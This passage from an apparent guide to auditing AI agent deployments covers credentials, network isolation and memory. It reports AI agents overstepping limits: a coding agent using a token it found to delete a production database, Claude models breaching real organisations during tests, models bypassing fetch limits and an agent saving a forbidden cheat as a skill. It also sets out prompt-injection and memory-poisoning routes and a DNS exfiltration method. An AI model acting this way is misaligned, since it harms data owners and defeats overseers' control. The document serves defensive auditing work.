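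| Query accounts, 1.8 | Any SQL query | Gives the model any record the account may read; may change records if the account can write | Unresolved until the account's rights are known | Database account; database server | **Open-ended** |
| Run Python, 3.1 | Any Python program | Whatever the container allows | Unresolved | Container user; container | **Open-ended** |
| Draft payment, 1.2 | Payee, account number, amount, reference text | Creates a draft at the bank; the payee sees the reference if the payment goes through | Yes, until the bank releases the money | Bank credential; bank's computers | Narrow, with free text |
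| Notes, 1.0 | Read or write; any text | Stores text that later sessions can read | A note can be deleted, but actions based on it remain | Agent program's account; agent's host machine | Narrow, with free text |

Each row also has a server address where one applies, a fingerprint, and a note of the evidence behind each entry.

The mail tool brings in outsiders' text, and the mail, database and notes tools can all give the model private data, so two of Willison's three conditions are present. The third is a way to send data out. The payment draft is one, but a clerk sees the reference text before the payee does. The only other possible way out is the Python tool. If its container can open a connection to the outside, the agent can send out company data without approval, which contradicts the claim. The manifest shows only that the tool accepts a program, not whether the container can open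 such a connection.

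## Tracing permissions and credentials to what they allow in practice

The tool list names the account each tool acts under, but a reviewer still has to find out what that account can do. The reviewer also has to look beyond the listed accounts, because files that a program can read may contain other credentials.

### Permission and effective authority

The computer scientist Mark Miller distinguishes permission from authority in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006). A program's permissions are the actions the system lets it perform directly. Its authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs. Suppose a program has no permission to write to a file, but can send messages to a second program that copies whatever it receives into that file. The first program then has the authority to change the file.

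An inventory should record the written permissions, because administrators can look them up and change them. But a risk claim depends on effective authority, which is everything a system can do with its permissions, including through other programs, files and credentials it can reach. If the invoice agent can get money released through two other programs, it can pay people even if its own bank credential doesn't allow payments.

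The principle of least privilege, the usual way to keep authority small, holds that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), arguing that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege. It also makes an inventory of permissions easier to compile, because there are fewer to trace. Stix and colleagues recommend the same principle for AI systems.

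Deployers often grant more access than a task needs because it is easier. In an example from Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a firm's document agent is allowed to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. Programs can also have too much access because they inherit a user's permissions. A program that a user asks to copy one file normally runs with all of her permissions. Miller uses this example to argue that the system could open the source and destination files itself and give the program access to nothing else. The invoice agent's Python programs have the same problem, since a program that needs only one attachment can open every file that the container's user can open.

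### OAuth grants and scopes

Many services now issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on an account without knowing its password. The invoice agent's mailbox credential could work this way:

1. The agent's program asks the mail provider's authorization server for access and lists the scopes it wants. In OAuth, a scope is a short label such as "mail.read", and the provider decides what each label covers.
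2. The mailbox administrator signs in, sees the requested scopes and consents. The server records this permission as a grant.
3. The server gives the program an access token, which carries the grant.
4. The program presents the token with each request. The mail service checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request.

The inventory should record the scopes that the server granted, which may differ from those the program requested. It should also include the provider's definition of each scope, because the label can be misleading. "mail.read" may cover every message in the mailbox, including old correspondence about salaries, when the agent only needs this month's invoices. Many providers offer no narrower scope. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets a grant specify details such as one payee and one amount. This is useful for approving single actions, but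 the service has to support it.

Access tokens often expire within hours, but the server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can use to get new access tokens for months. An inventory that lists only the access token will show the grant expiring too early.

A token's scope limits the agent only if every service that accepts the token enforces that scope. Many tokens don't use OAuth scopes, and the person who creates a token may know what it is for without knowing what else it can do.

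### The PocketOS incident

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also had "blanket authority" over Railway's programming interface. The agent used it to delete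 the volume that held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete volumes.

He also published the agent's later explanation, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's after-the-fact account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. The explanation also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but that instruction had no effect on what the token could do.

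Railway confirmed in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token had account-wide scope, "the maximum access possible". Railway also offered tokens for one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, and OAuth access with finer permissions for outside applications. The process for creating a token did not make the choice of scope obvious.

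Crane had claimed that Railway had no scoped tokens at all. The two accounts conflict, but they may refer to different kinds of limit. Railway's workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, while Crane wanted tokens that are also limited in which operations they can perform. Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token limited to managing domains. A project token restricted to staging would have protected the production volume, but PocketOS might have needed a production token if its domains were in production, and that token might still have been able to delete the volume.

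Railway also kept a deleted volume for 48 hours if someone deleted it through the dashboard, but erased it at once if the request came through the programming interface. A customer had run into this difference less than two weeks before the agent's deletion. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. An inventory entry based on the dashboard's documentation would therefore have wrongly listed the agent's deletion as reversible.

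Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing the recovery. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) reports that deletions through the programming interface can now also be undone for 48 hours. This makes a mistaken deletion less damaging, but it does not reduce what an account-wide token can do.

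The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though reports give different dates. A news report reprinted as AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the same report places the incident one day after Railway's 23 April announcement. Crane also places the deletion the day after that announcement, on a Friday afternoon. The database's own entry, listed on its *Railway API* page, gives 24 April. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April, by which time the story was in the news.

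A reviewer would have exposed the token by asking which credentials the agent could read, whether or not anybody had given them to it, and what each issuer accepts them for. A list of the credentials PocketOS gave the agent would have left this one out, and if she had found the token and asked what it was for, she would have been told "domains". She would have had to search the files the agent could open and then check the token's scope with Railway.

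### When other services accept a credential

Even the issuer of a credential may be wrong about what it can do. On 20 October 2026, an outside attacker broke into Railway's own systems. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker used a flaw in the isolation between customers' builds, the jobs that turn source code into running software. The flaw let the attacker read some files on the host machine, including one that contained a credential that Railway's build servers used.

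Railway intended this credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling service also accepted it. Through that service, the attacker read the stored histories of other builds, including some of their secrets. The credential could also fetch saved copies of source code. The attacker used it to get a copy of the repository that holds the code for many of Railway's own services, and searched that code for further weaknesses. The attacker eventually obtained and decrypted some customers' stored settings, in at most 1.85% of workspaces (about 100,000).

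If a reviewer had asked Railway's engineers what the build credential was for, they would have given an honest but incomplete answer. What a credential can do depends on the services that accept it, so the reviewer would have needed to ask the owner of each internal service which credentials it accepts.

Railway revoked the credential on the evening of 20 October, but the attacker already had the source code and later used information from it in the attack. Revoking a credential that an agent should not have had likewise doesn't undo what the agent did with it, so the reviewer also has to consider what the agent could have copied or changed while it had access.

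### Calculating what the invoice agent can reach

In the hypothetical case of the invoice agent, the search finds four credentials. The clerk approves payments in a small internal program called the approval service, which releases the money using its own bank credential.

| Credential | Where the reviewer found it | What it can do | Who confirmed this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Agent's main program | Read every message in the shared mailbox | Mailbox administrator |
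| Database account | Agent's main program | Read every table, but change nothing | Database administrator |
| Bank credential | Agent's main program | Create payment drafts, but not release money | Bank |
| Deployment token | Settings file in the Python container | Install new versions of the approval service | IT department |

The first three entries are reassuring because they show that the agent can't use its database account to alter the supplier records the clerk checks against, and that the bank won't release money on the agent's credential.

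The agent got the fourth by accident. A programmer who maintains both programs copied a settings file from one project to the other, and the file contained the deployment token.

To find out what this token adds, the reviewer can calculate the closure of the agent's rights. She starts with the rights the company granted, adds every right that these make obtainable, and repeats the step with the larger set until a round adds nothing. In symbols, if *R*₀ is the set of granted rights, each round produces

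*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ { *r* : some rule says that a set *A* of rights gives *r*, and *A* ⊆ *R*ₖ }

and the calculation stops when *R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ. The rules are facts about the deployment, such as "anyone who can run Python in this container can read its files". Leaving out the notes tool, the calculation for the invoice agent goes as follows.

| Round | Rights added | Reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Read mailbox, query accounts, run Python, draft payment | The company granted them | 4 |
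| 1 | Read the container's files | Python programs can open them | 5 |
| 2 | Use the deployment token | One of the files contains it | 6 |
| 3 | Edit the approval service | The deployment system accepts the token | 7 |
| 4 | Release payments | The edited service can tell the bank to release money without waiting for the clerk | 8 |
| 5 | None | No rule applies | 8 |

The agent's written permissions allow it to draft payments, but in practice it can also release them. If this route is open, the payment part of the company's claim is false, even though the bank credential is as narrow as it should be.

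The third round also requires that the container can connect to the deployment system, because a program has to present the token there to use it. If the network settings block that connection, the calculation stops at six rights. Until someone has checked those settings, the reviewer should assume that the connection works.

Revoking the token is the simplest remedy, and it leaves five rights. Deleting the settings file is not enough, because the agent may already have copied the token into its notes.

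The calculation always finishes if the list of possible rights is finite. Each round except the last adds at least one right, and the reviewer never removes any, so a list of 100 rights needs at most 100 rounds. The order in which she applies the rules doesn't affect the result.

Finding the rules is the hard part. For each right in the set, the reviewer can ask what the agent could read with it, whether any of that is a credential, and which programs act on anything the agent could write. People can also grant rights, and a capable system might persuade them to, so the rules should also cover any administrator who grants access on request.

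For a claim that the agent cannot do something, omitting a rule is a much more serious mistake than including one that would rarely work in practice. The omission can make the agent look safer than it is, while the extra rule only adds a route that somebody has to rule out. The result also doesn't depend on how likely the model is to follow a route. The agent may never open the settings file on its own, but hidden instructions in an invoice could direct it there.

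### Why no method works for every system

Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that this question can be impossible to answer in general. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that thing, such as "read" or "edit". A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns.

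Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether some sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it. They proved this question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. The proof builds commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, so that the right appears in a new cell only if the machine eventually halts, which no algorithm can determine for every machine.

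The same paper proves that the question becomes decidable for systems in which each command makes only one change, and for systems that can't create new users, programs or objects. In both cases, the work needed to answer it can still grow very quickly with the size of the system. The stricter take-grant model allows only a few fixed ways of passing on rights. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that an algorithm can answer the question for this model in time proportional to the system's size.

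Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that the question can remain undecidable even when rights can be added but nothing is ever removed. The closure calculation finishes because its list of possible rights is fixed in advance.

The invoice agent fits that restriction as long as it can't create new accounts, tokens or containers. If it could, each new one might have rights that the reviewer had not listed. She could forbid creation, which is the better choice for this agent, or treat all the accounts it might create as a single account with every right that any of them could have. The second option may produce false alarms, but it keeps the list finite without leaving out any route the agent could use.

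The undecidability result means that no tool can give a correct yes-or-no answer for every possible system, so any tool has to restrict the systems it accepts, raise some false alarms, miss some routes, or sometimes fail to give an answer. The result doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what one particular deployment allows.

### Automated policy analysis in cloud services

Large cloud providers choose the first option and analyse policies written in a restricted language. A cloud policy is a set of rules about who may perform which operations on which resources, and a company may have thousands of them. In 2018, John Backes and colleagues at Amazon described Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logical formulas. To check whether a new policy allows anything that the old one did not, Zelkova looks for a request that satisfies the new formula but not the old one. A proof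 that no such request exists covers every possible request, which testing could not do. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer uses this method to find, for example, stored files that outsiders can open.

Comparing policies in this way doesn't reveal every chain of rights. Suppose a user can't read a company's stored files, but can start a new server and assign it a role that can. She can then have the server read the files for her. Principal Mapper, an open-source tool from the security firm NCC Group, looks for such chains in Amazon Web Services accounts. It draws a graph in which an arrow from one user or role to another means the first can obtain the second's access, and then follows the arrows. This is a closure calculation with rules the tool's developers wrote in advance.

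Such tools would be useful for the invoice agent if its database and containers ran in a cloud account. But a tool that reads only the cloud provider's policies can't show what the bank accepts, and it may miss a token a programmer has pasted into a settings file. The PocketOS token was also text in a file. A reviewer therefore has to search for credentials separately and add what she finds to the rules herself.

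### How well scanners detect excess permissions

Another kind of tool reads an agent's configuration and flags permissions that the agent's task doesn't seem to need. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these tools on 1,187 declared configurations from six sources. It scored each tool by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses excess permissions or raises false alarms.

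A scanner that combines five simple rules had an F1 score of 0.654 on the pooled data, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission. The scanner found 91% of the excess permissions, while flagging everything finds all of them. These figures imply that about 51% of the scanner's flags were correct, compared with 43% for flagging everything. On this evidence, the scanner would save a reviewer some work, but about half of its flags would be false alarms.

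The pooled score also combines very different results, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists separately:

| Source | How the researchers decided which permissions were excess | Flag everything | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Language models judged them | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Language models judged them | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| mcp | Language models judged them | 0.654 | 0.644 |
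| injecagent | They relabelled the attacker's tools in an existing test set | 0.750 | **0.961** |
| sweagent | They counted permissions that the agent didn't use in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| synthetic | They added unneeded permissions on purpose | 0.763 | 0.842 |

The best score, on injecagent, is the least informative because the tool the task needs always comes first in that source's lists. Zhao and colleagues found that a rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names or permissions, scores a perfect 1.000. A high score there may therefore reflect the order of the tools. The synthetic source has a related weakness, since the researchers created the excess permissions to be detected.

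On mcp and sweagent, the combined rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. The sweagent labels are also questionable, because an agent may need a permission it didn't use in one run. The invoice agent might go a month without opening a spreadsheet and still need access to them.

That leaves crewai and n8n, where the advantage over flagging everything remained after the researchers' checks on how they had built the data. The advantage is small for crewai and large for n8n, though the n8n score is still only 0.411. The language models that supplied the labels also agreed least on these two sources, so some of the advantage could come from errors in the labels.

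The spread between sources matters more than the pooled score because a company's deployment may resemble one source much more than the others. The rules could save a reviewer a great deal of work if the company's configurations are like those in n8n, but she might do as well by checking every permission if they are like those in mcp. The pooled score of 0.654 also depends heavily on the large tool servers in the mcp source. A language model used instead of the rules had a somewhat higher pooled score, 0.695, but its results varied just as widely.

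All of these tools start from declared permissions. If a company ran the combined rules on the invoice agent's configuration, the rules might rightly flag the database account because it can read every table. They couldn't flag the deployment token, because the configuration doesn't mention it.

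## Establishing network access

We still don't know whether the invoice agent's Python container can connect to the outside, or whether it can reach the deployment system that accepts the stray token. The programmers could be wrong even if they are sure they set up the container without internet access. In 2026 Anthropic was just as sure about some of its test environments, and it took about six months to discover its mistake.

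### The test environments that were online by mistake

AI developers measure how well their models can hack by giving them exercises in simulated networks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had escaped their isolation and entered another company's systems. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) a week later. The report covers 141,006 runs in which the company's Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model went online and broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April, and all involved environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers.

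In each test, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The machines were online, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but neither company says in its account who was responsible for checking the connection.

The first review, in July, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. With a reliable record of each environment's network access, it could have looked up which runs to examine instead of searching for them.

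OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had also reached the internet in a test at Irregular that was meant to be isolated. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model exploited a weakness at another company. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies Meta's evaluator as Irregular.

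Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic counted a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The disagreement matters because disabling one scenario does not help if others have the same fault. Irregular says it has fixed the problem. It plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers and to recheck tests before each run, and it has promised a white paper on good practice. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not disclose the total number of incidents.

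An outside investigation may settle some of this. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR had not listed a report on the incidents by 23 November 2026.

### The checks that were missing

Anthropic's July report names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two companies could have validated every internet path before the tests began, monitored the logs in real time, and reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards.

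One test connection before the first run would have exposed the fault, and it would probably have been the easiest check to do. The machines were presumably online in every run of a misconfigured test, but the models rarely used the connection to attack anyone. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, so somebody reading a modest sample of transcripts would very likely have found no attacks.

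Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the environment. Testers should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that checks each action as the model requests it. If the model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

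While making these changes, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found other misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that in October Anthropic also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

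### Why a prompt, a contract or a diagram is not evidence

A prompt that rules out internet access, a contract that requires isolation and a diagram with no line to the outside all record what somebody intended. An administrator can open the network by editing a firewall rule without changing any of them. They are still worth collecting, because a reviewer needs to know what the network should look like to spot a difference. The inventory should list them as intentions, separately from the results of any check.

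A prompt can't block network access either, but it can make harm less likely. Anthropic now wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which might be false. Instructions can also affect what a model does. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

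### Listing the permitted destinations

The reviewer starts with a list of every destination that each part of the deployment is allowed to contact. Besides websites, the list can include four other kinds of destination that are easy to miss.

**Name lookup.** Before a program can connect to a site by name, it has to get the site's numeric address from a name server. If the company's name server does not have the address, it normally forwards the request to the name server for the site's domain, which is the registered part of the name. An attacker who owns a domain can use this to receive data from a container that cannot open outside connections. A program in the container looks up a name made of a customer's details followed by the attacker's domain, and the attacker's name server logs that name.

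The method is slow but practical. A domain name can have at most 253 characters. If about 200 of them carry data at 5 bits each, one lookup carries 125 bytes. A list of 10,000 customers at 20 bytes each would take 1,600 lookups, which a program could make in a few minutes.

**Package mirrors.** Python programs often need packages, which they download from a public registry or from a mirror, the company's own copy of the registry. If a mirror lacks a package, it may fetch it from the public registry, which sends the package's name outside the company's network. Some mirrors also accept uploaded packages, which other machines may then install.

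**Hosted tools.** A model vendor may offer a tool that fetches web pages from the vendor's own servers. This traffic never passes through the container's firewall, so the firewall can't block it, even if a requested address contains company data. Any limits on the tool itself also need testing. Anthropic puts length limits on some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions, but several of its models got around them with free link-shortening services, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

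**Internal addresses.** People who write rules to stop data from leaving often consider only external addresses. But an internal mail server can forward a message to anyone, and on many cloud machines a program can request credentials from a fixed internal address.

The list should cover the container, the agent's main program and the host machine separately. The model writes the programs that run in the container, so it can use any connection the container allows. In the main program, it can normally only choose inputs to code somebody else wrote, unless that code has a flaw.

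### Reading the enforced rules

Next, the reviewer gets the rules from the component that enforces them, such as a firewall. A settings file in the company's code repository contains the rules somebody requested, but the firewall may be running an older version.

Sometimes nothing enforces a network rule. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, accepts network policies even if the installed network software does not support them. An administrator can then see the policy listed while the connections it should block still work. Proxies, which relay connections and can refuse those to unlisted sites, have a similar problem. Many deployments tell programs to use the proxy through a setting that a program can ignore. Unless a firewall also blocks direct connections, the proxy's list restricts only the programs that follow the setting.

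### Probing from inside

The rules cover every destination but may not be in force. Probes test whether they are, though only for the destinations the tester tries, so the reviewer needs both. The tester can proceed as follows:

1. Start a new instance with the same software, account, settings and launch command as production.
2. Using the agent's own Python tool, try to send a random code to an outside server that the tester controls. Repeat this by name and by numeric address, over both versions of the internet's addressing system, on several ports, and with and without the proxy.
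3. Look up a random name under a domain that the tester owns.
4. For each allowed site, try to upload a harmless file to an account that belongs to the tester.
5. Ask any hosted fetch tool for a page on the tester's server.
6. Try to open connections to sensitive internal systems, without presenting a credential.
7. Check the tester's server and name server for the random codes.
8. Repeat the outside probes from a machine that is known to be online.

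The seventh step is needed because a program inside the container may report an error even though its data reached the server, for instance when a firewall blocks only the reply. The last step guards against the opposite mistake. If the tester's server is down, every probe fails and the container appears to have no network access even if it does.

The probes should carry random codes and never real data, since one that succeeds would otherwise be the leak it was looking for.

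Anthropic recommends a more ambitious test for cyber evaluations. The tester first has the model examine the configuration for weaknesses, then tells it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally with a second isolated environment around the first. A capable model may find routes that a fixed script would miss. If it finds none, the result shows only that this model failed in the attempts it had. A better model might succeed, whereas the result of a fixed script doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

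### Dividing the checks between two organisations

When two organisations share a setup, each can assume that the other has checked the network. Anthropic wrote the prompts and Irregular built the environments, so the false statement came from one company and the open connection from the other. A joint inventory should give each check one named owner:

- The organisation making the risk claim writes the list of permitted destinations, and the other confirms that it can enforce the list.
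- The organisation that runs the machines exports the enforced rules and reports every change to them.
- The organisation that doesn't run the machines does the probing, so that nobody certifies their own work.
- Both receive the log of outgoing connections, and either can stop a run.

Shared logs are useful because they do not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic tested monitors that read its models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A firewall log would still have recorded the outside addresses.

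The invoice agent's company and the model vendor each control part of the agent's setup. Only the vendor can export the settings for hosted tools, but the company can test whether those tools have network access by having the agent use them to request a page from the company's own server.

### No network, a list of allowed sites, or open access

The work of verification depends on how much access the deployment needs.

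| Setting | What somebody has to verify | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| No network | The rules block everything by default, including name lookup and internal addresses, and every probe fails | Programs in this environment cannot send data out directly |
| List of allowed sites | All of the above for unlisted destinations, plus what each listed site accepts and who can read it | Programs can send data only to the listed sites and in the listed ways |
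| Open access | Which data and credentials the agent can reach, whether monitoring detects misuse, and how quickly somebody can stop a run | Somebody will probably notice certain kinds of misuse; no claim that data cannot leave |

If the container has no network access, the reviewer can do much the same checks however many programs run inside it. The agent's main program runs outside the container and still needs its own checks.

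A list of allowed sites takes more work because permission to contact a site usually gives access to everything the site offers. Blocking uploads can also take more than withholding a password. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account, using a key the attacker supplied. This was possible because Claude's tool for running code could connect to Anthropic's API by default. Keeping the company's own keys outside the environment, as Anthropic now recommends for cyber tests, would not by itself prevent this. The component that relays the API calls also has to reject every other key.

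When a model has open internet access, the reviewer has to rely on detection. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access in a cyber test that began on 25 July 2026, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. OpenAI recounts that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the scope of the test. The prompt had named the networks the models could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet.

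Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers all three settings. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, the cloud version had internet access off by default while the agent worked. A user could turn it on for the whole internet or for a list of sites, which could start empty or from a preset of sites programmers commonly need. The user could also allow only the types of web request normally used for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data out by putting it in a web address.

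As an exception to this default, Codex ran a setup script with internet access before the agent started work, so that the script could install packages. A tester would correctly find the network open during setup and closed afterward, so an inventory of such an agent needs an entry for each phase. The reviewer can learn from the documentation which settings to look up, but she still has to check which ones this deployment uses and whether they work.

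### The invoice agent's network row

In the hypothetical invoice agent case, the programmers say the container has "no internet". The IT department exports the enforced rules, and a tester from outside the agent team runs the probes.

| From | Destination | Enforced rule | Probe result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Name lookup | Answers for listed names only | Random name did not reach the tester's name server | Closed |
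| Container | Company package mirror | Download only; holds approved packages and fetches no others | Test upload failed | Closed |
| Container | Public code-hosting site | All request types allowed | Test file arrived in the tester's account | **Open** |
| Container | Other outside addresses | Blocked | No codes arrived | Closed |
| Container | Company's internal network | All addresses allowed | Connected to the deployment system | **Open** |
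| Main program and host machine | Mail provider, database, bank, model vendor | These four only | No codes arrived at the tester's server; vendor's fetch tool is off | Only transfers that the data rule permits |

The code-hosting site is on the list because a programmer needed a library for reading unusual invoices and could not find it on the mirror. He only needed to download it, but the rule also allows uploads. The agent has no account on the site, but a supplier could hide a working credential in an invoice, along with an instruction to use it. The agent could then publish the customer list without a clerk's approval, which contradicts the part of the claim about company data.

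The container needed access to the package mirror, but whoever wrote the internal network rule took a shortcut and opened the whole internal range instead of one address. The container can therefore reach the deployment system, where the IT department has already confirmed what the deployment token can do. The agent's calculated rights now include all eight, among them the right to release payments, so the payment part of the claim is also false.

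The company can fix these problems with small changes. It can copy the library to the mirror, take the code-hosting site off the list and limit the internal rule to the mirror's address. It should still revoke the token, because a later rule change could make the deployment system reachable again. The claim lapses when anyone changes the network rules or permissions, so the company then has to export the rules again, repeat the probes in a fresh instance and issue a new claim with a new start date.

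## Recording memory and shared storage

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. If the invoice agent seems to remember a supplier, a program has saved text and later put it back into the model's input. The network checks can miss where this text is stored, because the agent can save a note on its own machine without opening an outside connection.

Memory or shared storage is an affordance because it lets the agent carry information, instructions or whole procedures into a later session, or pass them to another agent. A limit that holds within one session may therefore fail across several. Suppose the company splits the invoice agent's work so that one session reads strangers' emails and another queries the accounts. If both sessions use the same notes, an instruction in an email can still reach the session that has the customer list.

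Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too. The researchers added a single false instruction to a tool's result in the first session, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. In 15% to 46% of these runs, depending on the memory system, the agent followed the instruction in at least one later session. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside documents led commercial ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about their users.

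### Six kinds of memory

The inventory needs a row for each place where text can persist.

| Kind | Who can write | Who can read | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | How to confirm deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the current session | The user, the agent's program, and anyone whose text a tool returns | The model and its vendor | Until the session ends, except for logs and summaries | Whoever can log the model's input | Search logs and summaries, then ask in a new session |
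| Provider's memory feature | The provider's software, often from any text in a session | Usually every session under the same account | Until the account holder or provider deletes it | The account holder, as far as the provider allows | Get the provider's retention terms, then ask from the same account |
| Files the agent writes | Any program with write access | Any program with read access | Until somebody deletes them or rebuilds the machine | The machine's administrator | Search the disk and backups |
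| Databases it searches | Anyone who can add or change a record | Any account with read rights | Often years | The database administrator | Search tables, indexes and backups |
| Saved skills | The agent, and anyone who can edit the skill library | Every session that loads the library | Until somebody removes them | The library's owner | Remove the skill and any built from it, then list what a new session loads |
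| Storage shared between agents | Every agent with access | Every agent with access | Until its owner clears it | Its owner | Clear it, then look from each agent |

Even the text of the current session can remain stored after the session ends. The agent software described in *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens a long conversation by replacing its earlier part with a summary, but keeps the original on disk, where the agent can look it up.

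The main thing to find out about a provider's memory feature is who shares the memory. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude tie stored memories to a user's account. This keeps customers' memories separate from each other, but ten instances of an agent that a company runs under one account may all share a memory. Mem0, a memory system for agents, keeps all users' entries in one physical store and filters them by user when the agent searches, so users' entries stay separate only if every search applies the filter. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with invented users in which a search of a common pool returned one user's entries to another.

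Providers also change these features. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, a public entry on OpenAI's product, lists access to chat history and stored memories under one heading but says under another that memory was off at launch. Both may have been true at different times, so the row needs a date and a version.

Switching off the memory feature doesn't prevent a model from storing information elsewhere. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

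### Skills that an agent saves for itself

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure for completing a task. A skill can specify which tools to use, in what order, and how to recover from errors. Adding one can change what an agent does without changing the model or the tool manifest, so the fingerprints of the tool entries won't show the change.

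Karten and colleagues report that an agent playing a factory-building game found a forbidden shortcut, used it despite a reminder not to cheat, and saved it as a skill. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, retells the case and adds that the software applied such changes "without review". Karten and colleagues instead explain that the software records what triggered each change and keeps earlier versions, so that somebody can undo a bad one. Both accounts can be right, because a version history only helps after a change has taken effect. Karten and colleagues conclude that safe deployment also needs narrow permissions and independent checks of what the agent has saved.

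In their software, a saved entry belongs to one session unless somebody explicitly requests a global one, which later sessions can also use. The inventory should record this default and who can override it, including whether the agent can do so.

Removing a bad skill may not be enough if the agent has already built others from it. In a study that Lin and colleagues describe, removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agents' lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

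### Storage shared between agents

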